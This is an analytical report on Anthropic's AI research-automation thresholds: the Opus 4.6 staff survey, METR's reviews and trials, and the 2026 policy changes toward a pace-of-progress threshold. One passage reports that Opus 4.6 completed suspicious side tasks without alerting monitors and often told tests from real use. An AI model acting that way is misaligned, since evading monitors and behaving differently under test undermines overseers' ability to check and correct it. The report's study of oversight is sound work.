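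| Main question | Can the model completely automate a junior machine learning researcher? | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools? |
| Rule-out score set in advance | Fewer than half say yes, and the median estimate of the productivity boost is below threefold | None |
| First answers | None said yes; two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 11 unlikely, 3 likely within three months, 2 already possible |
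| Estimated productivity gain | Median 100%, mean 220% | Median 100%, mean 152% |

Anthropic noticed that several of the five people who had not answered "unlikely" for Opus 4.6 had contradicted themselves, for example by saying that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help, or that it made them only slightly more productive. After following up with all five, Anthropic reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

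Anthropic described no similar check on the other 11, although someone could equally have said that the model had made them several times as productive and then answered "unlikely". Estimates of the productivity gain ran as high as 700%.

The follow-up may not have been necessary. The first answers would have been good enough under the rule Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5, because five out of 16 is 31% and a median gain of 100% is only a doubling. It was also easier to answer yes this time, because the question now allowed three months for improvements. Anthropic could have kept the old rule, reported the five answers unchanged and still ruled out the threshold. Dropping the rule and then revising the answers made a defensible result look weaker.

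A sample of 16 is also very small. If the 16 had been randomly selected from Anthropic's technical staff, five positive answers would be consistent with about 11% to 59% of all technical staff agreeing (a 95% confidence interval). Even no positive answers would be consistent with about 17% agreeing. The share of staff who agree is also only indirect evidence of what a model can do.

Anthropic preferred a survey to more tests because it thought that measuring its models' effect on real work could be cheaper and more accurate than writing a fixed set of tasks. It said it had changed who took part in the survey because the heaviest users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use the model may not know what it can do. Anthropic wanted to hear from a wider range of staff in future.

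The comments were more informative than the counts. Several people thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job, and with some guidance it had sometimes finished a week of junior work in less than a day. But it lacked "taste", struggled to change its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. Staff also doubted that it could manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities or weigh the company's competing priorities. Kirgis and colleagues later saw much the same faults in Opus 4.8.

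Anthropic also looked at how its staff used Claude Code and found a significant number of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. The threshold requires a model to *fully* automate the job, so these failures are direct evidence against Opus 4.6 having crossed it. They would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had published how many there were, what the tasks involved and whether the experimental scaffold would have fixed them.

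### How certain Anthropic was

Anthropic called the rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it was in a "gray zone", unsure how far the model was from the threshold. It thought models would very likely be able to cross the threshold in the near future. It also thought it plausible that a model with highly effective scaffolding was already close, and noted that some surveyed staff believed this of Opus 4.6.

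Anthropic was more definite in its official determination, stating that the model "does not cross" AI R&D-4. Yet it explained its extra precautions by pointing to uncertainty about whether the model had reached that threshold. These positions are consistent if Anthropic thought a crossing was unlikely but possible. However, its policy treated a threshold as crossed unless the company could show otherwise, so the strength of the evidence mattered as much as its best guess.

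Mowshowitz reacted to the staff survey with "Yikes". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he agreed that Anthropic could release the model with ASL-3 safeguards but thought the system for deciding this had "broken down", leaving the company to rely on impressions and ad hoc conclusions. He added that every other company's system was worse. His criticism is fair, but he could make it partly because Anthropic had published the 11-3-2 split and its own misgivings.

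### METR's review

Anthropic used the same survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument in March and April and saw unpublished material, including the survey questions and a summary of the follow-up conversations.

METR sorted its objections by how much they mattered. It considered these significant:

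- **The lowest answer was too high.** The most cautious option on the main question covered everything from no chance to just under 50%.
- **People may be bad at answering.** METR doubted that staff could accurately judge how AI affected their work, and especially how much better elicitation could make a model they had not used for long.
- **Full automation is not the only danger.** Like the critics who thought the threshold too high, METR pointed out that progress could speed up enormously before AI took over the whole job.
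- **Other fields may differ.** Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for the automation of other dangerous research, such as research on weapons. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

METR classed three other problems as minor: the small sample, the risk that staff might feel pressure to give a more reassuring answer in a direct conversation than in a survey, and the survey's wording. Anthropic had titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that it would be one of the main inputs to the decision. The table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so anyone reading it would know which answer the company expected.

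METR also objected to the claim that no participant believed the model met the threshold, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR thought it would be more accurate to report 15 answers below 50% and one unclear. METR removed the objection from its final review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

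If METR had seen only Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed mainly because of evidence from its own tests and from public use. Some of what Anthropic shared privately also helped, such as examples of the model's mistakes.

The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. It did not do so, and it redacted nothing.

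Most of METR's suggestions would take little effort to adopt. Anthropic could let respondents enter any percentage, or at least offer an option such as "<1% chance". It could also use neutral wording, survey more people and report how long each had used the model. METR also suggested tracking figures that do not depend on opinion, such as how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient.

### Why METR distrusts self-reports

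METR had found in an earlier randomised trial, published in July 2025, that people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for several years. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

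The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. After the trial, they believed the reduction had been 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

If Anthropic's staff misjudged their gains by the same factor, about 1.5, their median estimate of a doubling in productivity with Opus 4.6 would correspond to an actual increase of about a third. This is only an illustration, because Opus 4.6 was much stronger than the models in the trial and Anthropic's staff had far more practice with AI than the trial's participants.

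The developers in METR's trial thought AI was more useful than it was. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they probably overestimated Opus 4.6, which would make the rule-out safer. But the survey's wording might have led them to underestimate the model, and nobody knows which effect was larger. METR's trial is therefore a reason to distrust the survey as a measurement, but it does not suggest that the model was closer to crossing the threshold than the survey indicated.

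METR started a larger trial in August 2025, and in February 2026 it explained why the results were unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so the trial likely underestimated AI's benefits.

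Even so, developers from the first trial now seemed to finish about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. Both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but said the data were weak evidence of how much. It decided to change the experiment's design.

The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as a guide to what AI can do. The gap between what people believed and what METR measured is still a good reason to be cautious about surveys. Anthropic would also find it hard to replace its survey with a similar trial, because its researchers would presumably be at least as reluctant as METR's participants to work without AI.

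### Acting as if the threshold had been crossed

When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had planned for when it could no longer judge well whether a model had crossed the threshold. It promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Each report would meet the AI R&D-4 standard for a written case on misaligned goals. Anthropic said this would let it comply with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases".

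The idea is clever because it is hard to tell whether a model can fully automate a job but much easier to tell whether it is better than an existing model. It also took little extra work, since Anthropic already had the required security in place.

Anthropic applied the plan to Opus 4.6 and published the report on 10 February 2026. A week later it released Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model that had still passed most of the rule-out cut-offs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6 maintained that the model had not crossed AI R&D-4 but said the company had "proactively implemented" the safeguards. Anthropic checked whether its three main arguments about Opus 4.6 still applied, rather than writing a whole new report. Those arguments were that the model had limited ability to commit sabotage, that it probably had no inclination to, and that monitoring and security left it few opportunities.

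Anthropic's handling of this had two weaknesses. First, the promise covered only models after Opus 4.5, which was the first to reach the cut-offs. Anthropic did not write a full case for Opus 4.5, and relied on a preliminary audit and its belief that it could make at least as strong a case as it had for Opus 4. Second, Anthropic published the report on Opus 4.6 a few days after releasing the model. It had prepared the report by the release, but outsiders could not check the argument before people began using the model.

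A written case also requires judgement. It replaces the question of whether a model can do a job with the question of whether it might sabotage the company, which may be just as hard to answer. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. The model could also often tell tests from real use, even when it did not mention this. Anthropic did not think either finding was serious enough to change its decision, and Mowshowitz agreed in his second post on the model that its ability to recognise tests was not yet distorting the results much.

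Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the software that tested the model. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit this, though it found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals. A company that relies on its models this way needs an outside check on its written case. METR provided one for the Opus 4.6 report, after reading passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asking more than two dozen questions.

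Acting as if the threshold had been crossed was a workable approach for AI R&D-4. It meant that Anthropic had met the main requirements that a crossing would have triggered, even if it was wrong to conclude that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. If the precaution was unnecessary, Anthropic lost little more than the time it took to write the report.

The same approach would not work for AI R&D-5. That threshold required at least ASL-4 security, but Anthropic had not worked out the other safeguards in detail, so it could not put them in place as a precaution.

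Taking precautions also hides information if the company keeps announcing that its models are below the threshold. Governments and other developers would want to know when a leading company can no longer tell whether its model could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic gave that kind of warning about weapons in May 2025, when it said it could not clearly rule out the need for ASL-3 and had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It could have used the same wording for research in February 2026. "Not ruled out" would have described its evidence on Opus 4.6 better than "does not cross", and it would have required no new safeguards.

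## Thresholds based on the pace of AI progress

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped asking whether a model could do a junior researcher's job and replaced AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 with a single threshold. This threshold is met if models could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or have sharply increased the pace of AI progress. Anthropic declared it met on 10 November 2026. No developer is publicly known to have declared an upper threshold on AI research crossed before then.

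Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the declaration in an amendment to Anthropic's IPO prospectus. Anthropic wrote that its decision reflected how fast it was progressing overall and how capable it expected later models to be, not anything it had seen its current models do. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the declaration was about where the company expects its research to go.

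### Two ways to meet the threshold

Under the current wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the first way to meet the threshold is for models to be able to do the work of all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those people cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would meet it. This cost limit is easier to meet than the one in Google DeepMind's second research level, which required models to do the work for a fraction of what people cost. Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to replacing its staff.

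The second way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. Automated research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
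3. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to speed up even more.

The third condition separates a single jump in speed from a feedback loop. Suppose a generation of models takes six months to develop, and each generation makes research 20% faster than it was with the previous one. The second generation takes five months, and the tenth takes about five weeks. Suppose instead that the first generation makes research 20% faster, the next adds 10%, the next 5%, and so on, so that the pace levels off at a little under one and a half times where it began. The two cases look identical after one generation, so someone has to judge which is under way before there is enough data to tell.

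### What a doubling means

Anthropic's example starts with a year in which developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms, which gives a ninefold "effective scaleup" (3 × 3). Doubling the pace means making two years of that progress in one year. Because each year's gain multiplies the last, that would be an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one.

The example also shows how much AI would have to contribute. The table uses Anthropic's illustrative starting figures and varies the two sources of progress.

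| Yearly gain from computing power | Yearly gain from algorithms | Total | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1 |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 27-fold | 1.5 |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 81-fold | 2 |
| 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | 2 |

If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Google DeepMind also uses a tripling of algorithmic progress as its example for its first research level, so on these figures the two companies' thresholds coincide. In the last row, overall progress also doubles, but half of the extra progress comes from buying more chips. Whether that would satisfy the second condition depends on what counts as "substantially attributable" to automation.

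### Three wordings in under five months

The threshold was simpler when Anthropic introduced it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set it at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate at which capabilities improve.

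The difference is large because research also depends on chips, the time experiments take and having good ideas left to try, so twice as much output per researcher may produce much less than twice as much progress. In the Opus 4.6 survey, the median employee had already estimated that their productivity had doubled, so on the second reading Anthropic might have had to declare the threshold crossed as soon as it adopted the policy. By October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated in the same period that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

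In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions", a second change that Anthropic did not mention in its explanation. People could disagree about how to measure progress in 2018–2024, but that progress had happened. Nobody can observe the new baseline, because it describes a company that develops AI without using AI.

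In July, Anthropic revised the threshold to exclude a case that this baseline would have counted, in which AI only keeps progress from slowing. If good ideas became scarce and the pace would otherwise have halved, AI tools that kept it steady would make progress twice as fast as it would have been without AI, even though it had not accelerated. Anthropic decided that this should not count because the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop better AI systems at a growing pace. It therefore added the comparison with the fastest pace it had observed. It also changed the condition on future acceleration from "could" to "seems likely".

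Both July changes make the threshold harder to meet. They are reasonable for a threshold about acceleration, but they leave out another danger. If a company depended on AI for half of its progress, its staff might understand much less of the research than they used to. Anthropic conceded in the July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's 2025 thresholds for self-improvement also depend on a model's effects. The High threshold still requires an effect equivalent to giving every researcher a mid-career assistant. One way for a model to reach the Critical threshold is to produce a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

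OpenAI's Critical level requires a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, which means five times the pace. On Anthropic's illustrative figures, where normal progress is ninefold a year, that would be 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, a year, compared with 81-fold for Anthropic's own threshold. A company could therefore meet Anthropic's pace condition and still be far from meeting OpenAI's. If OpenAI doubled its pace, a generation that took five months in 2024 would take two and a half months, while the Critical level requires one month.

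The High level is much lower, and OpenAI may be close to it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days while people direct it and set the priorities. An intern who needs direction is less useful than a mid-career engineer, but OpenAI could run thousands of interns at once. The definition of High does not specify whether many weaker assistants are equivalent to one very good one. In the announcement, OpenAI reported on a research goal and made no determination about whether the system reached High.

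OpenAI is still working towards fully automating research. The Indian Express reported that the company was aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028.

### How Anthropic's estimate approached two

Before its November declaration, Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026, covering models up to 15 July. rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, observed that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because models had saturated its best tests. Anthropic wrote that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

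A private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but told the reviewers it was "plausible" that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

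METR had much better access than in its earlier reviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The team's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

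METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered the company's pace that autumn.

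The table lists the estimates. Those from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are taken from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public Risk Report, August | Less than 2 | Effect of AI on progress, to July |
| METR's calculation from the private report | 1.97 | The same, from one indicator |
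| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 | Overall speed-up |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 | AECI, without the latest unreleased models |
| METR, November | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | AECI, with unreleased Anthropic models |
| METR, November | 1.4 | The same index, with models from all developers |
| METR's overall judgement, November | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | All the evidence it saw |

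Most of these numbers are below two, but close enough that the answer depends on the choice of data. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. On 2 November, Anthropic was still telling investors that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, though it "may imminently meet" it. Eight days later it removed the sentence about its current models.

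### Seeing the change in time

A developer needs several data points to detect a change in pace. Suppose an index normally rises 12 points a year, and any one model's score can be 3 points too high or too low. Two months after the pace doubles, the index is only 2 points above its old trend, which could easily be measurement error. After six months it is 6 points above, and the developer can be fairly confident that the pace has changed, but by then it has made a year's progress in half a year.

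Anthropic's own experience was worse. METR had a full year of data on the faster period, including data on models that only Anthropic's staff could use, but METR's interval still ran from well below two to well above two. Anthropic first warned investors in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. Zinner found that, a week later, Anthropic added that this had already happened.

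The policy avoids the delay by allowing Anthropic to act on what it "expects". If Anthropic expects, based on its latest internal models, that progress will double over the coming year, it does not have to wait for the year to end. The second condition of OpenAI's Critical level has no such provision and requires the faster pace to last for several months.

The drawback is that the decision is only as good as the forecast, and recent forecasts have been poor. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Both forecasts were too low, and a company that had relied on them would have missed the threshold. Forecasting therefore helps with the delay only if the company is willing to declare a crossing on uncertain evidence,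 as Anthropic was in November.

### Separating AI from other causes

Progress could also speed up because a company hired more people, bought more chips or had a run of good ideas. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed how uncertain this was. Other factors probably played a part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

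That guess easily meets Anthropic's second condition, which requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be plausible. The first condition requires progress to be twice as fast as it used to be, and also twice as fast as it would be today without AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase of 0.9, then other factors account for 0.18. Without AI, the company would now be progressing at 1.18 times the old pace, so its actual progress is only about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18) as it would be without AI.

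With the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier pace before both comparisons showed a doubling. That figure is within METR's range but well above its central estimate. This calculation, which is not METR's, assumes that the contributions are additive and that AI did not help in the earlier period. If models were already speeding up research in 2024 and 2025, the true pace without AI was lower and the current multiple is higher.

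On this reading, Anthropic had probably not observed the required doubling by October, and it was right to base its determination on expectations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and was commenting on her colleagues' report, took a different view. Mowshowitz quotes her as thinking that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed". Careful readers of the same evidence can therefore disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed, even when they use Anthropic's definition.

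The baseline is also a problem. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. METR also cautioned that the index may overstate how much models have improved, because it consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. However, further automation of research could make progress faster than the estimate suggests.

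Another way to look for the cause is to measure how much of the research AI does. In its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, Anthropic used its own models as raters and estimated that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Even if Claude finished that 26% instantly, the remaining work would limit the speed-up to about 1.35 times (1/0.74), so the share alone cannot explain a doubling. Most of AI's contribution must come from helping with work that people lead. Anthropic's researchers told METR the same, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

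Neither the index nor the twelvefold productivity estimate can replace a measurement of pace. The productivity estimate came from informal polls on the company's Slack, and METR considered it very weak evidence.

### Checking a developer's own figures

An outsider with access only to public models would have reached a different answer. Mowshowitz notes that the released models could be read as showing a single jump in capabilities, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise the usual rate of improvement. The estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR adds the unreleased models. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models, and METR could not explain the drop. Perhaps Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the rise since then look too steep, or perhaps Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

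METR had the internal data but could not publish much of it. It said that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster.

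McCandlish's argument is a good reason to hide the methods but a much weaker reason to hide the forecast, because Anthropic could publish what pace it expects, by when, and how confident it is without revealing how it trains its models. Zinner found none of these details in the filing, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss. If Anthropic published its forecast, outsiders could at least check a year later whether it had been right. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy.

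Because METR had outside access, the public learned that Anthropic's own figures put AI's acceleration of its research at a factor of 1.97. Without METR, the public would have known only that the factor was less than two.

### What meeting the threshold requires

Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to respond to the threshold by doing ambitious research on security, keeping complete logs of its important AI development work and using AI systems to search them for suspicious behaviour, systematically testing Claude's goals, and improving internal testing of its misuse safeguards. It also plans to publish its progress in Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews. The policy recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, such as security against the most capable states, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

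Meeting the threshold does not automatically trigger a pause. Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that meets the threshold. OpenAI's progress on its research intern makes that hard to show. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily.

Meeting the old AI R&D-5 threshold would have placed a much heavier burden on Anthropic, because of the unilateral pause or slowdown that Karnofsky described. Anthropic made its first declaration after removing that obligation. This fits the suspicion that the burden had discouraged earlier declarations. But by November the evidence for acceleration had also become much stronger, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a legal reason to disclose such an important development to investors.

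The declaration also exposed a gap in the policy. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold. But Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its overall pace and its future models, while maintaining that its newest released model had not met it. It is unclear whether any existing model now counts as highly capable. Pace is a property of a company and its sequence of models, so a policy that attaches safeguards to individual models needs an extra rule. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

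### Whether Anthropic raised the bar

The entry-level researcher threshold concerned one junior job, while the first part of its replacement concerns the entire research staff, including the people who choose what the company works on. Anthropic made the change two weeks after writing that it was becoming more difficult to confidently rule out that a model could do the junior job, and critics can fairly see this as moving a threshold just as models approached it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, any leading company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the event. He wants companies to honour their thresholds even then, because a commitment means little if it binds a company only when the company agrees with it. He had earlier called the 2026 policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

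Anthropic's defenders can reply that the real danger is AI progress that speeds up further AI progress and could overwhelm safeguards, rather than the automation of a junior job, and that the new threshold describes this danger directly. They are right about the danger. Events also support their reply, because the pace condition caught an acceleration that happened while people were still leading most of the research. METR had criticised Anthropic's February argument for overlooking the possibility of such an acceleration.

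Anthropic also didn't make every threshold harder to meet. AI R&D-5 already required two years of progress in one, so the pace condition keeps an old threshold with a revised baseline. Anthropic also moved AI R&D-4's main safeguard, a written case about misaligned goals, to a separate threshold for AI systems that might be able to sabotage the company. That threshold requires only moderate ability to act independently and deceive people, along with wide access to sensitive systems. Models can meet it well before they can do a junior researcher's whole job.

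Anthropic removed an intermediate warning. The old policy would have required it to announce, or at least argue about, when a model could replace its most junior researchers. After the change, Anthropic had nothing to declare until the pace of progress had doubled or was about to.

Anthropic seems to have seen this problem. Each version of its policy since February has included a remark that it "may be sensible" to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, and that trigger less demanding safeguards. By July it had added none, though choosing one would not have been difficult. Anthropic's own estimate in September, when it released Opus 5.5, would have met a threshold of one and a half times the old pace. That threshold could have required the company to start keeping complete logs and to publish its forecasts. A second threshold could have triggered a review once Claude led a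 quarter of the research, as measured by the Automation Index, with an outside body checking a sample of the ratings.
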